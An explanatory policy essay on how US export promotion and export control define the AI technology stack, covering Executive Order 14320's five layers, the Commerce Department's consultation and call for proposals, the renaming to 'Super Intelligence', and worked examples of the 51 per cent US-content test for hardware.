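# What counts as the AI technology stack in export policy

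## What a technology stack is and why export policy has to define one

A technology stack is a set of hardware and software layers that together deliver a working computer service, with each layer depending on the ones beneath it. The top layer of an artificial intelligence (AI) stack is an application that somebody uses. Below the application is an AI model, and below the model are the computers that run it and the buildings and power those computers need. Engineers use the word "stack" loosely, and exactly where a stack ends matters little for most of their purposes.

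The definition of the AI technology stack matters a good deal in export policy. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which told the US Commerce Department to help American companies sell complete AI packages abroad. In November 2026 the department named the first 33 consortia of companies whose packages American commercial diplomats will offer to foreign buyers from a "menu", as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. (Official texts had by then replaced "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", but the programme is the same.) In the same week another part of the department issued a rule on who needs permission to export advanced AI chips. The department therefore had to define the technology twice within days, once to promote sales and once to restrict them,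 and the two definitions were quite different.

### One request, from the screen to the power supply

Suppose a hospital doctor asks a program that searches patient records whether a patient has ever reacted badly to penicillin. The program is the application, the layer built for a particular job. It checks which records the doctor may see, fetches the relevant ones and sends them to a model with the question.

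The model is general-purpose software whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. A developer trains the model by repeatedly adjusting these numbers against a mass of data until the outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so a country can export the weights as a separate item. Developing the model also involves data labelling, in which people or other models mark some of the training examples with the right answer, such as "this scan shows a fracture".

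The hospital probably rents the computers that run the model from a cloud service, a company that sells the use of its computers over a network. The request goes to one of the company's data centres, a building that houses thousands of machines and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. There, a server, which is a computer that does work for other computers, handles the request. A server built for AI contains accelerators, chips that perform a huge number of simple calculations at the same time. Running a model consists mostly of such calculations. The answer returns to the doctor's screen by the same path.

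Different companies usually supply the different layers. Dean Ball, the order's primary staff author, gives a simplified example in his November 2025 Hyperdimensional essay, *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*. In OpenAI's data-centre projects, Nvidia supplies the chips, Crusoe constructs the building, Oracle operates it, and OpenAI provides the software. Ball adds that the real supply chain is vastly more complex.

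Google's measurements of the energy one such request uses give a rough idea of how much lies outside the chip. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. The accelerators took 58 per cent of that, so more than two-fifths went to something other than a working AI chip. The ordinary processor and memory in the same machines took 25 per cent, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand took 10 per cent, and cooling, power conversion and other building overheads took 8 per cent (the shares add up to 101 because of rounding).

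The same measurements show how much a total can depend on where the boundary is drawn. A narrower method, which looks mainly at the active accelerators, gives 0.10 watt-hours per prompt for Google's system. The fuller method gives 0.24 watt-hours, 2.4 times as much for the same service. Added components explain only part of the increase, since the accelerators alone account for about 0.14 watt-hours on the fuller method. The two methods also differ in their assumptions about how busy the chips are.

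Even in the fuller method, Elsworth and colleagues counted only the significant uses of energy that Google controls. They left out the user's device and the outside network, and left the training of the model to later work. The doctor's request depends on all three. The rule makes sense for a company that wants to know what energy use it can reduce, but an export agency has no particular reason to care what Google controls and would need a different rule.

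### Promotion and control

Governments act on technology exports in two ways. Export promotion helps chosen goods and services find buyers abroad. Export control bars certain goods from leaving the country or reaching certain users without a government licence. Both need a list of what they cover, but an error in the list does a different kind of harm in each.

A promotion list determines who gets government help. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's trade-promotion agency, describes that help in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A package that the department selects may receive introductions to foreign governments, a place at official events, faster handling of licence applications and referrals to federal lenders. The notice does not guarantee any of these benefits or that a foreign buyer will choose the package.

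The help is also limited. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the AI policy institute IAPS, put the unused lending capacity of the US Export-Import Bank at over $100 billion, and that of the Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries, at only $11 billion. Other industries have claims on the same money. If the definition of the AI stack included gas turbines, turbine makers would also compete for those loans and for the diplomats' time. If it left out something buyers need, American companies could still sell it, but without the extra support.

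A control list determines who must ask permission to export. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, sets out the general rules in *Part 730*, the opening part of the US Export Administration Regulations. Only a relatively small percentage of exports covered by the regulations require a licence application. Many items are not on the Commerce Control List, and many listed items need a licence for only a few countries. In other cases, the requirement can depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

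The rule of November 2026 combines these conditions. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence for specified chips and servers if it knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that sells more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' calculating power. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying buyers with US headquarters. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

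The Bureau of Industry and Security has a good defence of numbers this specific. Precise technical criteria let exporters work out for themselves whether they need a licence, whereas broad ones would leave them dependent on officials' rulings. The International Trade Administration, by contrast, promised in its call for proposals to interpret the layers "expansively", so that companies could propose products that work in practice. Broad wording suits an invitation, but it would be close to useless in a regulation that carries penalties, because exporters could not tell what was legal.

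The two lists overlap, most of all at the advanced chip. In November 2026 the US government reached an agreement with Qatar to allow exports of American semiconductors worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Commerce presented the deal as a partnership and a sale, but the government's contribution was permission to export. IAPS likewise expected that faster licensing could be one of the most valuable things the export programme has to offer, which would make the programme most attractive for sales to countries where American chips need a licence. The control agency also states both goals together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the United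 States as committed to spreading American technology for legitimate commerce while keeping sensitive technology from those who would use it against US security.

### What the order was for

Executive Order 14320 changed the emphasis of US AI export policy. The Biden administration had relied heavily on controlling advanced chips, and in January 2025 it proposed the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide system of limits on access to computing power. Allies protested the framework. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described the Trump administration's approach as actively promoting American AI overseas instead of relying mainly on restriction.

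The White House order aims to spread American AI technologies, standards and "governance models" worldwide, to strengthen relations with allies and secure the country's technological dominance. Its policy section adds a defensive aim, to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The order calls for "full-stack" packages that cover hardware, data, models, security and applications. Selected packages can receive loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance, and every proposal must comply with export controls.

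A week after the signing, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, explained why the government would promote a whole stack rather than help chip companies sell chips and software companies sell software. He said in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025) that the reason was the buyer. An American company that wants AI picks a cloud provider, then a model, then applications, and makes vendors compete at every step. A technology minister in another country does not make such decisions every day. Kratsios had spent much of the first Trump administration trying to persuade such ministers to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. He often failed, he said, because the United States had no attractive package to replace it.

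Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that the programme's main purpose was to get AI data centres built in other countries. He gives several reasons. American firms and their allies lead in chips, cloud computing and models now, but are unlikely to lead forever. Governments do not want to depend on foreign data centres for public services or national security, but many small national data centres make poor economic sense without cheap finance. The market might not build data centres in time in some strategically important countries. Orders from abroad would also encourage chipmakers to keep expanding production in the United States. And if American firms ran much of the world's AI capacity, it would be easier to cut off, for example, a drug cartel that was using AI on a large scale.

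Data centres alone would not achieve all of this. The United States might lend taxpayers' money for a data centre full of American chips, and the owner might then run Chinese models on it. Ball would count that as a strategic loss, even though American chip sales would rise. His answer is the stack, which defines the export as hardware, models and applications together. The drafters meant this definition to tie the subsidised machines to American software.

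This explanation comes from one drafter, who published it after leaving government and speaks only for himself. The order never mentions China or Chinese models, but his reading fits the line about adversaries' technology. Kratsios raised a similar worry at the CSIS event, where he said that governments will feed tax and health records into whatever models they adopt, and that it would be a huge problem if those models were not American.

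The definition sets out what a consortium must offer, but it does not by itself require a buyer to use every layer. The International Trade Administration requires each standing consortium to cover every layer "even if any individual transaction later uses only a subset", so a buyer could apparently take the American servers and get its model elsewhere. Preventing that would probably require conditions in the loan or the sales contract.

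### Three tests for a component

The definition did not settle what counts as part of the stack, even for the companies it was meant to help. In October 2025 the International Trade Administration (2025) opened a public consultation on the programme. Ball recalls that one question was whether anything in the definition needed clarifying or expanding. Companies were displeased because they had been waiting for the government to clarify it for them. Neither the order nor the call for proposals gives a general rule for what belongs in the stack, but three tests can help decide.

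Under a test of **need**, a component belongs in the stack if AI would stop without it. Accelerators pass, and so do electricity and the hospital's internet connection. The test is too broad because nearly everything passes, including the turbines and copper mines that the power supply depends on. The result also depends on whether "AI" means running a model or building one. A finished model can answer the doctor with no further data labelling, but its developer may not have been able to build it without any.

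**Specificity** means that a component is made for AI or mainly used for it. Model weights clearly meet this criterion, and so do most accelerators. Cooling plant and fibre-optic cable do not, since a bank's data centre needs them too. Ordinary processors and memory are harder to classify because they serve every kind of computing, yet they used a quarter of the energy in Google's measurements.

A component passes the **purpose** test if promoting or controlling it serves the policy. The result can differ between a promotion list and a control list. Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, belong on a control list, and Kratsios counted the restrictions on selling them among the strongest and most effective actions of the first Trump administration. But a health ministry shopping for AI has no use for one. The record-search program is the part the hospital wants, but it is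 hard to see what a licence requirement on it would protect. Purpose is also the only test that can take account of nationality. A Chinese model passes the need and specificity tests as well as an American one does, and on Ball's account, keeping Chinese models off subsidised American hardware was the reason for having a definition at all.

The tests can give conflicting answers, most plainly about electricity. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, which describes the same federal programme, lists energy infrastructure first among the parts of the stack. The order does not list energy, and the call for proposals treats energy, telecommunications and fibre as optional extras that a consortium may describe. The institute is right to include energy under the test of need, but the order is right to omit it under the test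 of specificity. Under the test of purpose, the answer probably varies by country, depending on whether a power shortage is what prevents a data centre from being built there.

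## The five layers in the American programme

On 23 July 2025 the White House published two different five-item lists of what makes up the American AI stack. The AI Action Plan, the administration's general AI strategy, lists "hardware, models, software, applications, and standards", as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Executive Order 14320 also lists hardware, models and applications, but it has data and security instead of separate items for software and standards.

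The order and the plan differ on software mostly in how they label it. Data pipelines, models, security tools and applications all consist largely of software, so the order splits the plan's single item into four. The plan also covered security, but only by asking for "secure" packages. Data, however, is an addition. A company that sells data-labelling services clearly fits the order's list but would have been hard to place in the plan's.

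The order's list governs the export programme because the order tells the Commerce Department what each proposal must include. People still use the plan's list, however. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, a legal note on the April 2026 call for proposals, first describes a full-stack package using the plan's five items, then sets out the order's five as the layers a consortium must cover. A company that relied on the plan's list might omit the required data component and prepare a standards component that is not required.

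The October 2025 request for information repeats the order's items almost word for word, but the call for proposals rewords several of them.

| Component | AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Executive Order 14320 (July 2025) and request for information (October 2025) | Call for proposals (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | "Hardware" | AI-optimised computer hardware, such as chips, servers and accelerators; data-centre storage; cloud services; networking; a description of how far these are US-made | Layer 1: AI-optimised hardware "and related infrastructure", including the same six kinds of product |
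| Data | Not listed | Data pipelines and labelling systems | Layer 2: same wording |
| Models | "Models" | AI models and systems | Layer 3: same wording |
| Security | Not listed, though packages should be "secure" | Measures "to ensure" the security and cybersecurity of models and systems | Layer 4: security and cybersecurity measures for models and systems |
| Applications | "Applications" | Specific uses, such as software engineering, education, healthcare, agriculture or transport | Layer 5: "sector-specific or functional" uses; new examples are finance, law, defence and government administration |
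| Software | "Software" | No separate item | No separate item |
| Standards | "Standards" | An aim of the order, but not a component | A factor in judging security, but not a layer |
| Energy, telecommunications, fibre | Not listed | Not listed | Optional information |

### The consultation

The Commerce Department's request for information, published in the Federal Register, contained 28 questions about the programme. Four directly concern what the stack is.

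In Question 4, the department asked whether it should clarify or expand the components in the order, and what "additional items" it should include. This wording did little to encourage comments that the list was already too long. Question 6, on the difficulties a consortium might have in preparing a proposal with every element, came closer to inviting them.

In Question 5, the department asked what factors should guide the evaluation of each component. A list of components does not set a standard of quality, so a consortium could enter a labelling system under "data" even if it was so poor that no buyer would use it. The department therefore needed a way to judge the quality of each component as well as check that it was included.

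In question 16, the department asked what requirements it should place on partnerships between consortia and companies that build, own or operate data centres and associated infrastructure but "are not traditionally understood as part of the tech stack". Under the order, every proposal must explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, yet the list of components includes the storage equipment inside a data centre and leaves out the building. A construction company could therefore be indispensable to a proposal without supplying any component of the stack. The department accepted in question 16 that such companies were outside the stack, but respondents could argue for including them in their answers to question 4.

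The International Trade Administration moved the deadline for responses from 28 November to 13 December after companies asked for more time (*Commerce Extends RFI Phase of American AI Exports Program*, 2025). In July 2026 the Federal Register page showed 238 comments on the docket, the public file for the consultation. SEMI, a trade association for the chipmaking supply chain, was among the respondents. The total covers comments on the whole programme, from foreign markets to loan terms, and respondents could choose which questions to answer, so it is not a count of opinions on the definition.

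The call for proposals does not summarise the comments or explain how the department used them, so tracing a change of wording to a particular comment would be guesswork. But several of its provisions correspond to questions in the consultation. The department had asked whether each consortium should have a lead entity, and the call requires an anchor member. It had also asked when a foreign country's "national champion" might take part, and the call allows such a company to be the main hardware supplier or the model provider in exceptional cases, for packages sold in its home country. On question 5, the department chose not to rank proposals by a fixed scoring formula.

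The department made modest changes on question 4. It kept five headings, loosened the one for hardware, gave more examples of applications and promised to interpret all five layers generously.

### What the new wording does

Neither the order nor the request for information uses the word "layer"; the request refers to "components" and "elements". The U.S. Department of Commerce was using "layer" by March 2026, in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), and the call for proposals numbered the layers from 1 to 5 in April 2026.

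A less visible change in wording probably matters more. The order lists what a package "encompasses", while the call from the International Trade Administration requires the package to provide "products or services for the functions described in each layer". A cloud company that rents out accelerators by the hour performs the function of Layer 1 even if it ships no hardware to the buyer. The newer wording suits the way many customers buy AI, including the hospital that rents the computers behind its record-search program.

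The description of the hardware layer also became more flexible. The order gives chips, servers and accelerators as examples of AI-optimised computer hardware, then lists storage, cloud services and networking as separate items, so a strict reader could require hardware and all three of the others. The call uses "including" to introduce all six as examples of "AI-optimized hardware and related infrastructure". A consortium could more easily argue that it may leave one of them out, or that something unnamed belongs in the layer.

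The call does not define "related infrastructure", so its scope is unclear. It could plausibly include cooling equipment designed for AI servers. Power stations seem much less likely to count, because the call separately invites optional information about energy, telecommunications, fibre and other "enabling-infrastructure considerations". If Layer 1 covered all of these, companies would have to describe them as part of the package, and there would be little reason to make the information optional. The call therefore seems to distinguish related infrastructure, which counts towards the package, from enabling infrastructure, which a proposal may mention, but it gives no rule for telling them apart.

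The order's hardware item included a description of the extent to which the hardware is made in the United States, and the call turned this into a separate test of US content.

The longer list of applications expands the programme less than it seems to, because the order introduced its examples with "e.g.", so software for banks or law firms could have qualified from the start. The new examples mainly reassure companies in those industries. The word "functional" may be more useful, because it covers tools built for a task rather than an industry, such as software that summarises meetings for any employer.

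Defence is the addition most likely to have practical consequences. Some military products come under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which are separate from the US export rules for most commercial technology. The order referred to US export-control regimes in general, but the call names the arms regulations and asks consortia to identify anything in their packages that may fall under them. A defence application can therefore help to fill Layer 5 and still need permission under stricter rules than the rest of the package.

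The order's security layer consisted of measures "to ensure" that AI models and systems are secure. The call drops "to ensure" and lists security and cybersecurity measures. The change may be only editorial, but the call's wording is easier to satisfy honestly, because a supplier can deliver monitoring software but cannot promise that nobody will ever break in.

The International Trade Administration promises to read all five layers "expansively". This most obviously helps useful products that don't fit neatly under the headings. It also makes it easier for a consortium to fill a layer in which it has little to offer, which works against the idea of a complete package. The promise covers only the definition of the layers and does not relax the other conditions. The rules on ownership and on suppliers from countries of concern appear in a different part of the notice.

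The department's press releases describe the stack even more loosely. The March 2026 release from the U.S. Department of Commerce omits data pipelines, cloud services and networking. A July update from the International Trade Administration (2026) lists the layers as "hardware, data, models, cybersecurity, and sector-specific applications". These are summaries for the public, and the omissions are probably not significant. A company deciding whether its product qualifies should rely on the call.

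### What happened to standards

The list of components no longer includes standards, but the policy still promotes them. The White House order states that the United States must ensure the worldwide adoption of American AI standards, and it makes the Secretary of State responsible for a strategy to export them along with the technology. Question 27 of the consultation was about how the programme might promote high-quality technical standards abroad.

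For the security layer, the call requires a proposal to identify the American cybersecurity standards, or comparable frameworks suited to the target market, that its security measures would meet. One example in the notice is the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute.

This is a sensible place for standards. A standard is a specification that many suppliers can follow, and buyers adopt it largely by purchasing products built to it. A standards layer would fit poorly with the programme's rules, which require the largest supplier in each layer, measured by value, to join the consortium. Nobody sells the NIST framework, so the layer would have no such supplier.

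However, the change narrowed the original aim. The Action Plan and the order referred to AI standards in general, but the criterion in the call concerns cybersecurity. For example, a consortium whose products followed an American standard for how AI programs exchange data would gain nothing under that criterion. It could still argue that the standard serves the order's broader objectives, which the department also considers.

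### What designation brings

Companies care about these headings because a package that covers them can win designation, and American officials promote designated packages abroad. The International Trade Administration reported 78 applications by July 2026, and the first list in November contained 33 consortia, or 42 per cent of that number. The department may have rejected the others or still be considering some of them. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counted 19 anchor companies, fewer than the number of consortia because several companies lead more than one.

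The department announced the list on 16 November, later than the timetable in the call implied. A company that applied on the last day, 30 June, could have expected a decision by about 20 September. In March, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) had already described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused.

The call sets no fixed limit on the number of designations. The department will designate any eligible proposal it finds to be in the national interest, but all the consortia will draw on the same limited diplomatic time and federal money.

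The call offers noticeably less financial support than the order seemed to. The White House order provides for "priority access" to federal financing tools and directs agencies to use them as far as the law permits. These tools include loans, insurance, co-financing, technical assistance and feasibility studies. The call offers "priority routing for available Federal financing referrals". A referral may get an application to the right office sooner, but the lender still applies its own legal limits and lending standards and can refuse.

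The priority review offered for export licences is similarly limited. It covers only applications linked to a package and does not change the conditions for approval.

Advocacy, the third main benefit, is also at officials' discretion. The International Trade Administration does not promise to advocate for any consortium in a specific way, and it keeps the right to support another designated consortium, or a US company outside the programme, when that serves the national interest. If two designated consortia wanted the same contract, neither could claim exclusive backing.

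Officials give a designated package "one or more" of the benefits when they judge this to be in the US interest. Designation could therefore mean little more than a listing and an appearance at an official event. Consortia pay their own application costs and receive no antitrust immunity, which is a concern because a group may include competitors.

Exporters of products outside the five layers can still seek other government help. The programme's website describes the programme as an addition to the U.S. Department of Commerce's existing services for exporters. Each federal lender also keeps its own authority, so the call does not stop one from financing, for example, electrical equipment outside the call's definition of the stack.

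How the order divides the layers also determines which companies must join a package's consortium. Suppose a package for a foreign health ministry includes $80 million of models and related systems from one company and $3 million of security monitoring from another, the only security supplier (the figures are invented). Because security is a separate layer, the monitoring company is the largest supplier in its layer and has to join. If the order had treated security as part of models and systems, the first company would have been the largest supplier in the combined layer, and the monitoring company could have remained a subcontractor, which the proposal would not normally have to name.

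Separate layers for data and security have also given companies in those businesses an obvious role, and some now lead consortia. The Free Press Journal names Snowflake, which sells data software, and Palo Alto Networks, which sells cybersecurity, among the anchor members. The Action Plan's list had no item for either business. Both companies might have qualified under "software" anyway, so their presence is only weak evidence that the order's wording brought them in.

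### From AI to SI

The programme changed its name after President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order's stated reason is that the older term no longer captures what the technology can do. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the full text, describes the aim as improving public opinion of AI after a backlash over electricity prices and jobs.

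The order uses the new name "Super Intelligence" for the technologies and systems that an existing federal statute calls "artificial intelligence", and it leaves the definition unchanged. The statute, as published on the government site govinfo, describes AI as a "machine-based system" that works with objectives set by humans. A simple program that sorts patient records can therefore count as Super Intelligence under the order.

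The five layers did not depend on the statute. Executive Order 14320 never defines AI, and its list includes things that are not themselves AI, such as servers and labelling systems. According to *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a report on the designations by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the November 2026 announcement kept the same five headings but replaced "AI" with "SI". The report's version of Layer 1 mentions optimised hardware and omits "related infrastructure", but it is a short summary, like the earlier press releases, so it is poor evidence of a change in scope.

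The renaming makes documents harder to match. IT之家 reports that even the 2025 order has a new title in the announcement, *Promoting the Export of the American SI Technology Stack*. The September order did not require this, since it exempts earlier presidential actions and other historical documents from alteration. The office that receives proposals is called the National AI Center in the call, but on the department's website it is the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). The November export-control rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses the terms "SI semiconductors" and "SI models" but keeps the name "AI Diffusion Rule" for the Biden-era regulation it repeals.

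The definition of AI could still change in substance. The September order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence and to consider whether the new definition should modify or replace the existing definition of AI. The proposal must reflect the capabilities that the order attributes to "today's frontier systems", meaning the most advanced ones. Congress might adopt a definition limited to such systems, or the president might impose one on the executive branch through another order.

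Four of the five layer headings contain the word "AI", all except data pipelines and labelling. If the department defined "AI" more narrowly in those headings, a simple program that identifies crop diseases from photographs could no longer qualify for Layer 5, although agriculture has been one of the official examples since 2025. The chips and servers that run it might still qualify for Layer 1, because they can also run the most advanced models.

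## The hardware layer and the 51 per cent test

The Commerce Department measures the share of value manufactured in the United States only for Layer 1. A package in which that share reaches 51 per cent has an easier path to designation. Reaching the threshold can depend as much on what the consortium counts as hardware and how it values each item as on where the factories are.

### What Layer 1 contains

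The call for proposals gives six examples of what belongs in Layer 1: chips, servers, accelerators, data-centre storage, cloud services and networking. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) lists Nvidia and AMD for chips, Dell for servers, Intel for accelerators, IBM for storage and Amazon for cloud services.

The six items overlap. Accelerators are chips, and AI servers contain them. Storage equipment holds the data and model weights that the servers load. Networking equipment, such as switches and cables, connects the servers so that thousands of accelerators can work on one job. A cloud service is paid access to all these machines. A consortium that added up the six items separately could count one accelerator three times: as a chip, as part of a server and in the price of a cloud contract.

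Law firms have classified the items differently. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, a note on the October 2025 launch, classes chips, servers and accelerators as hardware but data-centre storage, cloud and networking as services. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* groups them all in one item, as the executive order does. Both readings are reasonable, since a customer can buy storage drives or rent space on someone else's.

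The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page, on the programme's website, describes Layer 1 differently, as "data centers, cooling systems, chips, servers, storage, and networking hardware". It omits cloud services, but this probably means little because the call expressly includes them and is the more authoritative document. The page's additions matter more because they suggest that the department meant the call's undefined phrase "related infrastructure" to include at least buildings and cooling.

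### The formula

The International Trade Administration presumes that a package has enough US content if the following share is at least 51 per cent:

**US-content share = value of US content in Layer 1 ÷ total value of Layer 1**

US content means value that originates in US-based manufacturing, including the cost of US inputs, US assembly and US services associated with the manufacturing. The test therefore depends on where a server's production takes place, regardless of whether its brand is American.

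The consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to demonstrate the percentage. If the department later learns that the true figure is lower, it may ask for adjustments. Because the department also considers matters such as national security and cybersecurity, it may decline to designate a package that reaches 51 per cent, and it does not automatically reject one that falls short.

Another passage in the call seems stricter. It describes the hardware provisions as "required" unless the department makes a case-by-case exception, and it links those exceptions to packages with certain foreign companies. On that reading, an ordinary American package would have to meet the test. The lenient reading is more likely, because the passage on designation decisions deals directly with packages that miss the percentage. The Department of Commerce's *FAQs* slightly support it. Their example of a package that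 fails the programme's requirements is one whose ownership cannot be confirmed, and they do not mention low US content as a reason for refusal.

US export agencies used this kind of threshold before the department applied it to AI. Under the International Trade Administration's *Policy Requirements for U.S. Advocacy*, officials presume that supporting an American bid for a foreign government contract is in the national interest if US goods and services make up at least 50 per cent of its value. They can support a bid below that level, for example because it would probably lead to further American exports, and they can refuse one above it. The US Export-Import Bank (EXIM) has a 51 per cent threshold, also with exceptions. Under its *Sub-51% U.S. Content Criteria*, a sale may qualify for an exception if, for example, it would keep an American factory open.

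### How the boundary changes the result

A hypothetical package contains $600 million of servers with 40 per cent US content and $150 million of networking equipment with 50 per cent. The US content is worth $240 million in the servers and $75 million in the networking equipment, for a total of $315 million, or 42 per cent of the $750 million package. The package would need another $67.5 million of US content to reach 51 per cent. If the networking equipment stayed the same, the US share of the servers would have to rise from 40 to just over 51 per cent.

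The consortium might find it easier to change the list of equipment. Suppose the project also needs $100 million of cooling equipment, $100 million of power equipment and a $250 million building. The table shows the result for different boundaries.

| What the consortium counts in Layer 1 (invented figures) | US content | Total value | US share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Servers and networking | $315m | $750m | 42% |
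| Servers, networking and cooling, with cooling at 90% US content | $405m | $850m | 48% |
| Servers, networking, cooling and power, with cooling and power at 90% | $495m | $950m | 52% |
| Servers, networking, cooling and power, with cooling and power at 10% | $335m | $950m | 35% |
| Servers, networking, cooling and power at 90%, plus the building at 10% | $520m | $1,200m | 43% |

The servers are the same in every row. Adding cooling and power equipment made mostly in America raises the package's US content from 42 to 52 per cent, just enough to pass. If the same equipment comes mostly from abroad, the share falls to 35 per cent. An extra item raises the share whenever its US content is above the package's current average, but the $200 million of cooling and power equipment would need about 85 per cent US content to bring this package to 51 per cent.

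The second row is close to what the department's documents seem to imply. The website names cooling as part of Layer 1, while the call treats energy as optional information. If the consortium follows both, it counts the cooling equipment, leaves out the power equipment and still fails the test. The website also names data centres, so the building itself could count. Much of the cost of a building abroad is likely to go on local workers and materials, so counting it would usually lower the US share. In the example, counting the building cancels nearly all the increase in US share from the cooling and power equipment.

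Whether power and cooling belong in the stack is a separate question from whether they help a consortium pass the 51 per cent test, but the present wording makes the two easy to confuse. A consortium could list American-made chillers as related infrastructure and keep imported transformers out of the calculation by describing them as an "enabling-infrastructure" consideration. The department could prevent this by publishing one list of equipment that every consortium must count, wherever it is made.

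Testing only the hardware also affects the result. Suppose the package includes another $400 million of data services, models, security and applications, with 90 per cent US content. Under the department's ordinary rule for supporting foreign bids, which considers the whole bid, the US share would be $675 million out of $1,150 million, or 59 per cent. The AI programme's test excludes the additional $360 million of US content, so the share stays at 42 per cent. This makes sense if the aim is to bring orders to American factories, because under a whole-package test American software could make up for servers built almost entirely abroad.

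### How much of an AI server is American

The 40 per cent in the example is an assumption, not an estimate for real servers. The true figure depends heavily on how the formula treats design and profit. Nvidia, for example, designs its accelerators largely in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, mostly in Taiwan. The United States could therefore supply much of an accelerator's value but very little of its manufacturing.

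Suppose an American company sells an accelerator for $30,000 (the figures are again invented). It pays foreign companies $9,000 to make the chip, supply the memory and put them together. Design costs $3,000 per accelerator, and the remaining $18,000 covers the company's other US costs and its profit. If only physical production counts, the accelerator has no US content. If design counts as a US service associated with manufacturing, the share is 10 per cent. If everything except payments to foreign suppliers counts, the share is 70 per cent.

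The U.S. Commercial Service, the department's network of export advisers, had already used the 70 per cent method in a version of its guidance archived in 2009. For a manufactured product, the exporter started with the ex-factory price (the price as the goods leave the factory) and subtracted the value contributed by foreign sources. Exporters could also count American marketing, sales, labour and distribution costs.

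The call for proposals takes its definition of US content from the current eligibility policy for the same service. Its wording about "U.S.-based manufacturing" sounds narrower than the old formula, but "U.S. services associated with the manufacturing" could plausibly include chip design. It is harder to see how the phrase could include all of a chip company's profit. The International Trade Administration's *Eligibility for Commercial Service Assistance* describes a service that helps small and medium-sized exporters in particular. A definition that works for a small manufacturer with its own factory may not suit a company that designs chips and pays others to make them.

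Other federal rules would treat the same server differently. EXIM counts foreign-developed technology as US content once an American company has owned it for a year, so a company that bought a foreign chip designer could count its designs as American a year later. For trade missions, the International Trade Administration's *Standards Compliant Check Quality Assurance and Control* accepts products manufactured in the United States and applies a 51 per cent test only to those made abroad and sold under an American firm's name. A server assembled in Texas from imported parts might therefore qualify for a trade mission as a US product, although the cost of those parts would count against it in the AI programme.

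Anyone who publishes an estimate of the American share of an AI server needs to explain how they counted design, profit and imported parts. Otherwise, one consortium could report 10 per cent and another 70 per cent for the same machine, and the department could not compare the two figures fairly.

### Cloud contracts in a hardware test

Cloud services make the calculation harder because the customer rents the machines instead of buying them. A server has a factory price, but the price of a cloud contract covers part of the cost of the servers along with electricity, buildings, staff, software and profit. It also depends on the contract's length, so a ten-year contract may be worth much more than a five-year contract for the same equipment.

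At first, it was unclear whether cloud services would count as exports. *America's AI Exports Program*, a set of recommendations from the think tank the Institute for Progress (IFP), urged the government to accept US-operated cloud services as a way of deploying American AI abroad, and noted that officials had yet to clarify what "deployment" meant. The call for proposals largely answers this by naming cloud services in Layer 1 and accepting services as well as products. Stan reports that one of the designated packages runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture.

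The call does not specify how a cloud contract should be counted in the 51 per cent test. When a consortium determines which company is the largest supplier in a layer, it must value goods at their ex-factory prices and services at their contract value. The rule on US content does not explain how to value services, and its definition refers only to manufacturing. The department's FAQs do not address this either.

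A hypothetical contract shows how much this matters. A cloud company charges $500 million for five years of computing. Its equipment costs $250 million, of which 40 per cent, or $100 million, is US content. It spends another $80 million on electricity, buildings and staff in the customer's country. The remaining $170 million covers American engineers, software and profit.

| Way of counting the cloud contract (invented figures) | Calculation | US share |
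|---|---:|---:|
| Count only the equipment behind the service | $100m ÷ $250m | 40% |
| Count the full contract, but only manufacturing as US content | $100m ÷ $500m | 20% |
| Count the full contract and subtract all foreign costs | $270m ÷ $500m | 54% |
| Count the equipment and the full contract as separate items | $370m ÷ $750m | 49% |

Only the third method gives a pass. It resembles the Commercial Service's old formula for services, which started from the contract value and made a similar subtraction. The second follows the call's wording most literally, since the call puts cloud services in the hardware layer but defines US content as manufacturing. But it would make almost any cloud contract look foreign, even one performed entirely by American staff. The fourth method mistakenly counts the equipment twice, an error a consortium could easily make if one member supplied the servers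 and another sold the cloud service.

The first method fits the purpose of the test best. It uses the place where the equipment was made, and the result is the same whether the customer buys the machines or rents them. The department would need to specify which equipment belongs to which contract, since a cloud company may use one server for many customers.

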